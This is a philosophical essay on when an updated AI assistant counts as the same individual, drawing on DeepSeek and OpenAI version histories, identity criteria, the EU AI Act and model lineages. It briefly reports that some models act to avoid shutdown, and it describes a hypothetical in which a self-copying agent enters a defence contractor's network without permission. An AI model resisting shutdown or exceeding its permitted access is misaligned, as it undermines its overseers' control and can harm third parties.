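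Sorting can also cause members to change. Children may learn faster among good readers, so a school that admits mostly good readers could improve the reading of the few weaker readers it admits. The philosopher Tim Lewens described a similar case in biology, in which an animal develops a trait only if enough of its neighbours have a certain trait, and selection keeps the number of such neighbours high. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, calls this "selection-on-development" and argues that the animal's development still explains its trait. That seems right for the weaker reader too, because the child still had to learn after the school placed them among good readers.

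### What the members are, and when one persists

All of these sums began with a list of members, and a different list can move the same events from one kind of change to the other. When someone becomes immune to a virus, the person has changed, and a doctor who follows 100 patients through an epidemic could describe 100 transformations. Inside each patient, though, a few cells have multiplied at the expense of others, which is variational change. Both descriptions are correct. The selection term is always zero if the only member is one patient, because there is no other member to differ from, but it may account for most of the change if the members are that patient's cells.

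The answer also depends on what counts as the same member at the start and the end. Suppose 100 wingless caterpillars become 100 winged moths. Most people would say that each insect persisted and grew wings, which makes the change transformational. Someone who insisted that a caterpillar ceases to exist in the chrysalis and a moth takes its place would say that no individual changed, and that each wingless insect left one winged successor. Either way, Price's equation assigns zero to selection and the whole change to its other term. But applying the version that separates growth from differences between parents and offspring requires choosing between these descriptions, and measuring wings can't show which is correct.

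For chat assistants, the group's members could be either versions or products. A version's weights are fixed, so if versions are the members, the weights behind a name can change only when one version replaces another. If products are the members, transformation is possible, but only if the GPT-5.5 Instant people used after the June update was the same product OpenAI first released, which their shared name does not establish.

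## When an updated assistant is the same individual

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and again in June. If the product itself changed, one thing must have lasted from the first release to the June update. Metaphysicians have two main accounts of how things last over time.

On one account, a thing is wholly present at every moment it exists. If a kettle is cold at noon and hot at five past, the entire kettle is there both times. On the other account, a thing is spread out in time, much as a road is spread out in space. The kettle has a cold stage at noon and a hot stage later. No stage warms up, and the kettle changes only in the sense that its stages differ. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis used "endure" for the first way of lasting and "perdure" for the second.

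The stage account doesn't imply that the product was several things, although stages may sound like a series of variants. Someone who believes in stages still accepts that kettles exist, and has to explain why a kettle's cold stage belongs with its own hot stage and not with that of the kettle next door, just as someone who believes that kettles endure has to explain why the hot kettle is the same one and not a replacement. So neither account settles whether GPT-5.5 Instant survived its updates.

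Both need a criterion of identity. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the usual form: for a given kind of thing, x is the same as y if and only if a certain relation holds between them. For mathematical sets, the relation is having the same members. Any such relation must hold between each thing and itself, and it must work in both directions. It must also be transitive, which means that if x is the same as y, and y the same as z, then x is the same as z.

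Many philosophers have doubted that human-made things have criteria for remaining the same individual. Their standard example is the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. An assistant that gets new weights, instructions and software one after another is a similar case. People have proposed or assumed at least five criteria that would cover it.

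### Weights and their history

Under the strictest criterion, assistants at two times are the same individual if and only if their weights are identical. A developer can check this by comparing two files, and there are no borderline cases. The criterion also suits a programmer who has tested software against a snapshot and wants the tests to stay valid.

But the criterion covers only the weights. Claude Code's performance got worse in the spring of 2026 even though its model's weights did not change. A bank's complaints assistant and a Spanish tutor can run on the same model, and it would be odd to call them one assistant. In other cases the criterion is too strict, since one more training step would end one individual and begin another. Ferrario makes this objection to the general rule that an artifact lasts only as long as its exact physical make-up. Under that rule, only things that never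 change could persist.

Under a looser criterion based on history, a later assistant is the same individual as an earlier one if and only if it has the earlier weights or weights that the developer produced by training those further. This fits how people think about living things. An oak shares little matter with the sapling it grew from, but a continuous process connects them. Further training also keeps most of what a model has already learned.

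If a continuous history makes an updated assistant the same individual, a problem arises when a developer copies a version and trains one copy as a tutor and the other as a sales agent. Both would be the same individual as the original, and therefore the same individual as each other. That can't be right, because the developer could delete one and keep the other. A rule that the history must not branch would avoid the contradiction, but then whether the tutor is the original assistant would depend on whether someone else had also trained a sales agent.

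### Function and trustworthiness

Ferrario's own criterion builds on an account by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artifact by its function, by how its parts work together to serve that function, and by the arrangement that engineers agree serves it best. On this account, an airliner and a rocket can't be the same artifact, because they work on different principles even though both fly. Ferrario's criterion leaves out both the weights and their history.

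AI systems fit this account only partly. One can state what a system does, for example "predict a patient's risk of sepsis from these measurements", but there is no agreed best arrangement of the parts of a chat assistant. Ideas about what counts as working properly also vary with the place and the use. Ferrario therefore puts trustworthiness in their place, by which he means a system's capacity to meet commitments fixed in advance. A system persists from time t₁ to time t₂ if and only if it meets three conditions:

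1. It has the same function at both times.
2. It has the same trustworthiness profile, which is the list of commitments it must meet, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%".
3. It has the same trustworthiness level, written τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

The level τ summarises how well the system meets its commitments. In Ferrario's simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is lower. Because the steps are wide, small fluctuations in accuracy don't end the system's existence. The criterion is attractive because it tracks what people rely on. A hospital can replace the servers and even the model, and still have the same diagnostic tool if it does the same job to the same standard.

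On the self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored between 0.8 and 0.9 until the June update raised its score to 0.967. By the same steps, its level is 0.5 at release, 0.5 after the May update and 1 after the June update. By this measure, it was still the same individual after the May update but not after the June update, because it had become safer. If OpenAI had promised only 0.8 and the top level started there, all three scores would be at the top level and the product would have remained the same individual through both updates. The answer thus depends on where the top level starts. Ferrario accepts that identity depends on the standards of the society that uses a system, but it is awkward that a developer could keep a product the same individual for longer by promising less.

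He also describes two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that run different models and differ in accuracy, reliability and safety, but have equal overall levels. By his criterion they are identical as sorting robots, but he adds that the management "finds this argument difficult to accept". The management's doubts seem reasonable, because the criterion shows only that the machines are interchangeable for sorting parcels, and they can be interchangeable while still being two machines. If one breaks down, the other keeps running, and the repairer needs to know which is which.

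Another of Ferrario's examples doesn't quite fit his definition. A bug makes a fitness app give some users poor advice, and its trustworthiness falls. Engineers replace the model, keep the same commitments, and restore the original level of trustworthiness. Ferrario concludes that the app did not persist, so the marketing team may fairly sell it as new. But the definition compares only the app before the bug and after the repair, when its function, profile and level are the same. His conclusion follows only if the definition also requires that the level not drop in between. He does write that the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times, but he leaves this out of the definition. This matters for chat assistants, which often get worse for a few weeks and then recover.

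### Goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach identity through legal liability. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies consult models from other companies, and at some point an AI gets into a defence contractor's network without permission. To respond, a court would need to know how many agents were involved and which one entered the network.

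They distinguish thin identity, which is needed to trace an AI's actions to a responsible human, from thick identity, which is needed to penalise the AI itself so that it has a reason to behave. Thick identity means dividing AI activity into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. By their criterion, AI systems at two times or in two places are the same agent if and only if they act to bring about one reasonably coherent set of goals. The systems need to behave this way, but they don't need to be conscious.

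They defend it with an example about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. If instead both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment, so the law must treat them as one agent and penalise both. In each case, a penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals.

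The same reasoning applies to promises. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. As Arbel and colleagues point out, this can reassure a model only if its goals concern the weights. If each conversation has its own goals, keeping the weights does not preserve what those goals concern.

The criterion gives little guidance about updates, though, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. They describe an agent that begins as Claude 6.1 and over time receives updated weights, a modified system prompt and new conversations. They ask when, if ever, the original agent ceases to exist, and answer that psychological continuity alone doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive. An AI's goals are also hard to determine, since two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

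This criterion has counterexamples that involve no updates. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use ChatGPT to negotiate the price of a car. One conversation aims at a low price and the other at a high one, so by this criterion there are two agents, although both people are using the same product and perhaps the same weights. Counting two agents may be right for deciding which of them lied about the car's mileage, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether ChatGPT is the same individual after its last update.

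### Names and roles

Users mostly treat an assistant as the same individual as long as the developer offers it under the same name for the same job. People treat football clubs and newspapers this way, and they still consider a club the same one after all its players have moved on. Users see the name, build habits around the product and pay for it, and they usually have no other information to go by.

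DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese AI company's record for programmers, shows how much the model behind one name can change. Between May 2024 and April 2026, it lists 11 changes to the model behind "deepseek-chat", which passed through the company's second, third and fourth generations of models. From August 2025, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" referred to the same model in two modes, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. By the name criterion, these were two individuals, even though they shared one set of weights.

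In April 2026 DeepSeek scheduled both names to end on 24 July. The model they led to would remain available under the name "deepseek-v4-flash". Judged by name, then, an individual that had survived 11 changes of model would end on a day when the model hadn't changed. That is a reasonable way to describe the end of a brand, but it would be strange to call it the end of an assistant. The role could outlast the name, since programmers could go on using the model for the same work. Judging by name and judging by role would then lead to different conclusions, so the criterion needs a rule about which one counts.

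### The criteria on six cases

DeepSeek also provides good test cases. On 31 July 2026, it put a new version behind the name "deepseek-v4-flash". It reported that the architecture and size were the same and that it had only repeated the post-training. On 10 September, it retired V4 Flash and began temporarily sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1 Flash as having a new architecture and new pre-training methods, so it was almost certainly not a further-trained V4 Flash.

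The third case is a plan that DeepSeek dropped. Under the launch notice, requests for the flagship V4 Pro would also go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, at V4.1 Flash's price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek announced the redirection on 9 September, postponed it on 10 September, and decided on 11 September to keep V4 Pro available, citing demand from users.

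The users who asked to keep V4 Pro were asking for the more expensive model. It cost 13.5 yuan per million output tokens off-peak, and V4.1 Flash cost 4. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4.1 Flash also did better on most of the tests both models took. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 90.6 to V4 Pro's 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 36.8 without tools, below V4 Pro's 42.7. DeepSeek didn't report the users' reasons, but a company that had tested its software against V4 Pro might well want to keep that model even if another had a better average.

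The table applies the five criteria to these cases and three others. The rows for the router and the A/B test concern whether there are one or two individuals at the same time.

| Case | Same weights | Trained from earlier weights | Function and trustworthiness | Coherent goals | Name and role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rewrites GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt | Same | Same | Same if the profile and level hold | Same unless the prompt changes the goals | Same |
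| DeepSeek repeats V4 Flash's post-training | New | Same if training began from the old version | Same if the profile and level hold | Unclear | Same |
| DeepSeek puts V4.1 Flash behind V4 Flash's name | New | New | Same if the profile and level hold | Unclear | Same |
| A router sends two messages to different models | Two | Two, unless one was trained from the other | One, if the commitments cover the whole product | One, if the models share goals | One |
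| A developer runs an A/B test of two versions | Two | One, if one was trained from the other | One if the levels are equal | Probably one | One |
| DeepSeek's dropped plan for V4 Pro | New | New | Same if the profile and level hold | Unclear | Same name, doubtful role |

Only the weights and name criteria give a firm answer in almost every case, and after the first row their answers nearly always differ. The other three criteria require facts that outsiders seldom have. For example, DeepSeek didn't specify where the July training of V4 Flash began. If DeepSeek started from the April version, the new version descends from the old one. If it went back to the model from before any post-training, the two versions are more like siblings, and the July version was a new individual by the criterion of history. A user would probably have noticed no difference between these two starting points.

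Ferrario's criterion is also hard to apply to the V4 Pro plan. His general definition compares two systems only if they went into service at the same time, which V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash did not. One can apply the definition by treating the service named "deepseek-v4-pro" as a single system observed at two times, but that already assumes, on the basis of the name, that there is a single system.

### Routers and conversations

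A router can change the model in the middle of a conversation, which raises the question of what the user was talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that he rejects the model partly because it is an abstract function, which doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to seems to. He rejects the hardware because data centres in New York, Texas and California may produce successive replies, which would give a single conversation several speakers.

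Chalmers's alternative is the thread, a sequence of temporary running copies, each taking over the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison of the thread to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which remains one cart with the same items even though computers in many places keep it going.

On this view, an individual can survive an update. If OpenAI replaces the weights between two messages and the new version receives the earlier text, the thread continues. But two people who open new chats with the same version at the same moment are talking to two different individuals. There are therefore far more individuals than products or versions, and most last only a few minutes. This is a plausible account of whom a user is talking to, but it can't show whether GPT-5.5 Instant changed or was replaced, because on this view GPT-5.5 Instant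 was never an individual.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting individual exists even within a conversation. When several models contribute to one thread, he argues, nothing in the processing corresponds to the character the user seems to be talking to, so its persistence is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree and argue that such characters could be real and psychologically continuous. This dispute is about minds. Whichever side is right, a product can remain the same product when a router switches between models, just as a hospital remains the same hospital when the night shift replaces the day shift.

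### Two versions at once

The versions in an A/B test are harder to regard as one individual than the versions before and after an ordinary update. An individual can be curt in May and warm in June. But suppose that at noon today version A is curt and version B, which the developer trained from A, is warm. If A and B are the same individual, that individual is both curt and warm at the same moment, so change over time can't explain the difference.

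A product can avoid this contradiction because it can have parts that differ. A person can have one cold hand and one warm one, and in the summer of 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a July version in Codex and an August version in ChatGPT. The criterion of history can't avoid the contradiction when it counts both versions as the same individual, because it then identifies them with each other and not with parts of something larger. So anyone who wants to count two simultaneous versions as one individual should treat the product as the individual, because if the versions themselves are individuals, there were two of them.

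Under Ferrario's criterion, the two versions in an A/B test are one system if their trustworthiness levels are equal and two if not. Since a developer runs the test to find out whether the versions differ in ways that matter, it wouldn't know how many systems it had until the test was over.

### Why similarity isn't identity

Similarity to the old version is not enough to make an updated assistant the same individual, because identity is transitive and similarity is not. Suppose an auditor decides that versions are the same individual if their scores on some test differ by less than 5 points. A product starts at 80, and two updates lower its score to 77 and then 74. By the auditor's rule, the first version is the same individual as the second, and the second is the same as the third, so the first and third must also be the same. But their scores differ by 6 points, so the rule also counts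 them as different.

Ferrario mentions this problem in an appendix, and it is why he requires levels to be equal rather than close: equality, unlike closeness, is transitive. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because enough small steps will add up to more than any threshold.

One way to remove the contradiction is to divide the scale into bands, as Ferrario's three levels do, and count versions as the same individual if they fall in the same band. If each band covers ten points, 80 is in one band, 77, 74 and 71 are in the next, and 68 is in a third. But then the versions at 80 and 77 are different individuals although they are only 3 points apart, while those at 77 and 71 are the same individual although they are 6 points apart.

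Another repair is to compare each version with the first version of the current individual and count a new individual when the gap reaches 5 points. But the number of individuals, and the update at which one replaced another, would then depend on when somebody began keeping records. If records begin with the version at 80, then 80 and 77 belong together, 74 and 71 form a second individual, and 68 begins a third. An auditor who started one update later would put 77 with 74 and 71 with 68.

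One could also count versions as the same individual if a series of small updates connects them. This relation is transitive, and it is probably closest to how people think of their friends, who change a good deal in forty years without anyone being able to name the day they became someone else. But it sets no limit on the total change. Twenty updates of 3 points would take the product from 80 to 20, and it would still be the same individual. The updates must also have actually happened, or else any two products would count as the same if someone could imagine enough intermediate versions. This criterion therefore depends on history again, and similarity only limits the size of each step.

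An auditor's tests have the same weakness. With 500 questions at each date and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor has about a 1 in 5 chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, and over a 99% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 68%. The auditor could easily report "no change" after each of the four updates and then find a large change between the first version and the last. All five reports could be honest and competent, because "no detectable difference" is a kind of similarity, and several undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one.

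### How the law decides

Regulators have to decide how to treat updated systems before philosophers agree on whether they are the same individual. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that triages emergency patients, must have it assessed before release and monitor it afterwards. The provider must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

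Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that this is in effect a criterion of identity over time. The first assessment fixes what the system is for and what counts as working properly, monitoring checks that this stays true, and after a substantial modification the law treats the system as new. This resembles his own criterion, but under the law it also matters whether the provider planned the change, which is not part of any of the five criteria. Two hospitals could receive identical updates to identical systems, and only one system would need a new assessment, because its provider had failed to describe the update in advance. That condition would be bizarre in a theory of identity, but it makes sense in a rule for deciding when to inspect again, since the assessors have already considered the planned changes.

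Ferrario tests the idea on a triage system in a hospital emergency department, which marks incoming patients as low or high priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the data no longer resemble the data the provider used to develop the system. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and explanations of what would have made a low-priority patient high priority, such as being ten years older and having a different illness severity score. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee.

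Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations for different patients have become so empty and repetitive that they are useless in conversations with families. The provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is substantially different and needs a full reassessment. That would be expensive, and the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions in the country.

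Ferrario sides with the clinicians, unless the provider had planned for the changes in its original commitments. The new fairness constraints and explanations altered the trustworthiness profile, which is enough to support his verdict. He also takes the nightly retraining as a likely sign that the trustworthiness level had dropped. This second ground is weaker, because he refers to an observed drop in accuracy but describes accuracy as stable when he sets out the case.

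The other criteria would be less useful to the hospital. If a change in weights made a new system, the hospital would have had one nearly every morning, too often for anyone to reassess it. If sharing a name were enough to make it the same system, nobody would ever need to reassess it. The criterion of history would also give one system if each night's training started from the previous night's weights, however useless its explanations became. Ferrario's criterion at least addresses what the clinicians were complaining about.

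The Act gives less guidance on whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Ferrario describes a vendor that offers two airports face-recognition systems of equal accuracy, one of which is faster and much more expensive. The authorities decide that the systems are the same for border control, since passengers have to queue anyway, and refuse to pay the higher price. The vendor replies that speed makes the faster one a different product. Ferrario finds no rule in the Act that settles this. By his own criterion, the answer depends on whether speed was among the commitments of both systems and whether their overall levels are equal.

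Most chat assistants aren't high-risk systems under the Act, but the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models they run on. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a modified model counts as a new one. Under these guidelines, a model remains the same model if its original provider develops it further after the large initial training run. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵.

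Under these guidelines, all the versions of GPT-5.5 Instant count as one model if they came from a single initial training run, and V4.1 Flash is a new model whichever name points to it. This test is close to the criterion of history, except that extensive further training leaves the model the same if its maker does it but can produce a new model if somebody else does. Who did the training matters here because the Commission needed to know who is responsible for documenting a model.

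Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create the individuals, as "algorithmic corporations" that humans own and AIs run. Each would have its own property and a digital certificate that must accompany everything it does. An algorithmic corporation would survive the replacement of every model inside it, just as an ordinary company remains the same legal person after all its staff and shareholders have changed. Courts could count certificates instead of having to work out how many agents there were. Arbel and colleagues also expect each corporation to develop consistent goals, since the AIs that control its money would have reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals. The certificates would identify the human owners even if that prediction is wrong.

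### Whether the count depends on the purpose

These rules give different counts because they serve different purposes, which raises the question of whether any of the counts is correct. John Locke noticed in the seventeenth century that "man" and "person" have different criteria of identity, so the question "is it the same?" is incomplete until someone adds "the same what?". The philosopher E. J. Lowe, on whom Ferrario relies, held that there is only one relation of identity, but that each kind of thing has its own criterion for it. This removes much of the disagreement about assistants. After the June update, users had the same product and a different version, and both statements are true because they are about different kinds of thing.

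The purpose matters because it determines which kind of thing to count. A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the same version, prompt and settings. A subscriber cancelling a contract needs the same product, and a court deciding whom to penalise may need something else. Once the kind is fixed, whether two things are the same no longer depends on anyone's purpose or interests. For example, whether two files contain the same weights is a matter of fact.

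An argument also has to count the same kind of thing throughout. A developer that advertises its assistant's two-year safety record is counting by product. If the assistant then causes harm and the developer replies that the version responsible no longer exists, it is counting by version. Either count may be reasonable, but a developer that uses the first to claim the record and the second to avoid the blame is no longer talking about the same thing.

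## Model lineages: descent, branching and retirement

DeepSeek repeated V4 Flash's post-training in July 2026 but didn't publish which weights it started from. Most developers don't publish this information either. The starting weights determine which versions form a lineage, a chain in which each version descends from an earlier one.

Descent is fairly easy to recognise among organisms because part of the parent goes into the offspring. A new version of a model can take weights, training data, training code, a system prompt, a name or reward signals from an older one. Reward signals are scores that steer a model toward some answers and away from others during training. A developer can keep any of these and drop the rest, so "GPT-5.2 descends from GPT-5.1" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies what the newer model took from the older one.

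### Four routes of descent

The simplest way to make a new version is to train the existing one further. The developer loads the weights of version 1, trains them on new examples and saves the result as version 2. In the diagrams, "base" means the base model, the one produced by the first large training run.

```
base ──→ version 1 ──→ version 2 ──→ version 3
```

Version 2 starts with everything version 1 had learned, including its faults, a little like a bacterium that starts with a copy of its parent's genes. The faults stay unless later training happens to overwrite them.

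A developer can also go back to the base model and do the post-training again with a better recipe.

```
         ┌──→ version 1
base ────┼──→ version 2
         └──→ version 3
```

If the developer trains version 2 from the base model instead of from version 1, version 2 contains nothing that version 1 learned in post-training. The two are siblings, similar because they share a base model and much of a training recipe. If a badly chosen reward signal caused a fault in version 1, the developer can drop the signal and version 2 will not acquire the fault.

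Merging combines the weights of two finished versions, usually by averaging them. If one weight is 0.30 in version A and 0.50 in version B, it is 0.40 in the merged version.

```
         ┌──→ version A ──┐
base ────┤                ├──→ merged version
         └──→ version B ──┘
```

This generally works only when A and B come from the same base model. In two models trained separately from scratch, the weights at a given position do unrelated jobs, and their average does neither. A merged version has two parents, like a child, but it is a blend of them at every point. (Many Victorian biologists thought that animal heredity worked by blending. They were wrong about animals.)

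Finally, a developer can train one model on text that another model has written. AI developers call this distillation.

```
base 1 ──→ teacher
              ┊  answers, used as training text
              ▼
base 2 ──→ student
```

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, much as a child picks up an accent, and inherits none of the teacher's weights. The student can be much smaller than the teacher, and the teacher can belong to another company.

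Real models mix these routes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training a base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". A version can therefore get its weights from the base model and some of its manner from whichever older models wrote the examples. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to combine the "training stacks" of its Codex and GPT-5 models. A training stack is roughly the training recipe and tools, so OpenAI combined two methods and may not have merged any weights.

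### Were GPT-4o's versions parents or siblings?

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025. It wrote that each one "involves new post-training", and that staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single updated model. It also wrote that post-training starts from "a pre-trained base model".

Read literally, this means that each update started again from the base model, making GPT-4o's successive versions siblings. OpenAI has never published how the versions descend from one another, so this is an inference. "New post-training" could also mean an extra round on top of the version already in service, with the remark about base models describing only how a model's first post-training begins.

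Two details suggest that the versions are siblings. First, OpenAI combined adjustments to the training process, and the natural way to combine two such changes is to run the process again with both. (OpenAI could instead have merged the weights of two trial models, and its wording doesn't exclude this.) Second, OpenAI wrote in its August 2024 log entry that its staff keep improving GPT-4o partly by removing bad data. Removing a document from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the removal helps only a model whose training starts from some earlier point.

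The update of January 2025, which moved GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff forward to June 2024, complicates the picture. Seven months of world events is a great deal of text. Developers normally add that much by continuing the large-scale training, before any post-training. So the base model itself had probably changed, and the tree may have looked like this:

```
older base (to November 2023)
  ├──→ GPT-4o, November 2024
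  └──→ refreshed base (to June 2024)
         ├──→ GPT-4o, January 2025
         └──→ GPT-4o, March 2025
```

In this tree, the January version descends from a sibling of the November version. Other trees also fit the facts. OpenAI could have trained the November version further on the newer text, which would make the January version its direct descendant. Or it could have trained a new base model from scratch, in which case the two versions would share a name but no weights.

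OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 the same June 2024 cutoff. Either a shared, refreshed base model or two separate training runs on the same collection of text would explain the match. OpenAI also listed "fresher data" among the changes in the April 2025 update but did not say at which stage of training it was added. The sibling reading seems more likely than not for updates that mainly changed GPT-4o's manner, but it is much weaker for the January update.

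Anyone with the weights could probably determine in an afternoon whether the versions of GPT-4o form a chain, each trained from the last, or are siblings, each trained separately from the same base model. Suppose each round of post-training moves the weights one unit, in a direction perpendicular to the earlier rounds. By Pythagoras' theorem, the fourth version in a chain is then √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 units from the base model, while four siblings are each 1 unit from it. If successive rounds move the weights in similar directions, the fourth version in the chain is more than 2 units away, while the siblings are still 1 unit away. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, so nobody outside the company can measure these distances.

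If the versions were siblings, what each passed to the next was data, reward signals and method, and it passed through the hands of OpenAI's staff. Whether that counts as inheritance depends on how much copying inheritance needs. Dupré (2017), in *The metaphysics of evolution*, separates replication, which is exact copying, from reproduction, which is producing again. All known organisms copy some DNA when they reproduce, but he sees no reason in principle why making a new member of a lineage should require copying anything. By that standard, sibling versions can form a lineage if each recipe derives from the one before. A bakery that adjusts its recipe every month has a lineage of recipes, although no loaf descends from another loaf. (Sourdough is the exception, since each batch starts from a piece of the last, and further training is the sourdough method.)

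Influence alone doesn't make one model a descendant of another. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) wrote that users' feedback about the model "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got warmer personalities and more settings for tone. If this influence made them GPT-4o's descendants, a rival company that built a warmer assistant in response to the same feedback would also have produced a descendant of GPT-4o.

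### Whether a lineage is an individual

Even if GPT-4o's versions form some kind of lineage, we can still ask whether that lineage is one thing that changed or only a series of things. Biologists ask the same question about species.

Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a particular branch of the tree of life with a beginning and an end, and that each tiger is part of its species much as a cell is part of a tiger. The traditional view was that "tiger" names a kind, and that an animal belongs to it by having the right features, just as a metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. Dupré says Ghiselin and Hull have persuaded most philosophers. On their view, tigers could lose their stripes and remain the same species, and a striped cat that evolved separately on another planet would not be a tiger, even if it resembled one perfectly. The equivalent claim about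 GPT-4o is that it could change its manner completely and still be GPT-4o, and that a rival's perfect imitation would be a different model.

Michael Ruse objected to the idea that species are individuals. The parts of a species are scattered and connected only by descent, he argued, which makes descent look like one more feature that defines a kind. Dupré answers that a species is a process. He compares living things with Jupiter's Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries because its winds keep renewing the pattern. A storm doesn't need an unchanging core or a sharp edge. Its stages belong together because earlier ones cause later ones, and descent connects the parts of a species in the same way.

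But Dupré thinks that a process also needs some integration to be an individual. Erosion, for example, is a process, but we don't count individual erosions. In species, he thinks sex provides the integration, because it connects contemporaries to one another as well as to their parents. Asexual organisms are connected only by ancestry, which he argues can't mark out a group. If an asexual species is defined as the descendants of certain founders, one must already know what made the founders a group, and pointing to their ancestors raises the same question about them. If a single organism can found a species, then every mutant founds one. He concludes that asexual lineages, the only kind for most of the history of life, are not individuals.

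His argument applies to models with little change. "Everything that descends from GPT-4o's base model" includes every version that customers fine-tuned for themselves, and also GPT-4.1 if the two products did share a refreshed base. Limiting the group to the versions that OpenAI called GPT-4o relies on the name as well as on descent. And if each new set of weights starts its own lineage, there are as many individuals as versions.

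OpenAI's method arguably resembles sexual reproduction, because staff test adjustments separately and then combine them, much as recombination brings together useful mutations from different ancestors. But this mixing also happens between products. The Codex and GPT-5 lines exchanged methods in GPT-5.3-Codex, and a technique that works in one model is presumably reused in the next few. Such ties would be a better reason to treat OpenAI's whole range as one loosely integrated process than to single out GPT-4o.

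The company behind GPT-4o held it together by deciding which versions carried the name, testing each candidate before release, and running the software that gave every version the same users and saved memories. Dupré allows for this, since he expects processes to get part of their stability from their surroundings and treats integration as a matter of degree. So the product has a fair claim to be a modest sort of individual process, and a stronger claim than a succession of weights alone.

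### Extinct, renamed or only withdrawn

A species can vanish from the fossil record because its last members die without offspring, or because its descendants change so much over the generations that biologists give them a new name. Palaeontologists call the second case pseudoextinction. By a common account, *Bison antiquus* became the modern American bison this way. A single lineage renamed three times leaves three "extinct" species and one living one, although the lineage never died out.

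On 11 March 2026, OpenAI removed the three GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which GPT-5.1 model they had used. A user partway through a long conversation would have seen the same text under a new model label.

GPT-5.1's retirement was pseudoextinction only if its successors descended from it, and OpenAI hasn't published whether they did. If each came from new post-training of a shared base model, GPT-5.1 left no descendants in ChatGPT, and a later model from the same base took over its conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as the first base model that the company had "fully retrained" since GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-5.1, 5.3 and 5.4 all relied on older large-scale training, and the break in descent came between 5.4 and 5.5. OpenAI has not confirmed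 this, and "fully retrained" doesn't rule out partial retraining in between.

Even the count of three retired models is doubtful, because GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 Thinking may have been one set of weights under two names. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more parallel computing, and o3-pro was related to o3 in the same way.

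GPT-5.1 had not disappeared everywhere either, since programmers can use its dated snapshot until 1 April 2027. Biologists call it local extinction when a species disappears from one region but survives in another, as wolves did in Britain. Most model retirements are also local at first. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages, which the table compiles from the retirement notices and the summer and November 2026 versions of *Deprecations*, the company's list of API shutdowns.

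| Date | What OpenAI withdrew |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, at the launch of GPT-5; restored within days after protests |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the API |
| 23 October 2026 | The snapshot of May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | The snapshots of August and November 2024 |

OpenAI's notice for 13 February stated that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". That was accurate, but the alias was due to be retired four days later, on a schedule OpenAI had given programmers in November. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, points out that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of GPT-4o later than November 2024, although in March 2025 it had planned one. So when the alias was retired on 17 February, the public lost access to the versions that ChatGPT's users had been talking to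 since January 2025. The November 2024 version remained available, but a programmer who "kept GPT-4o" after that day was using an older version than the one people were mourning.

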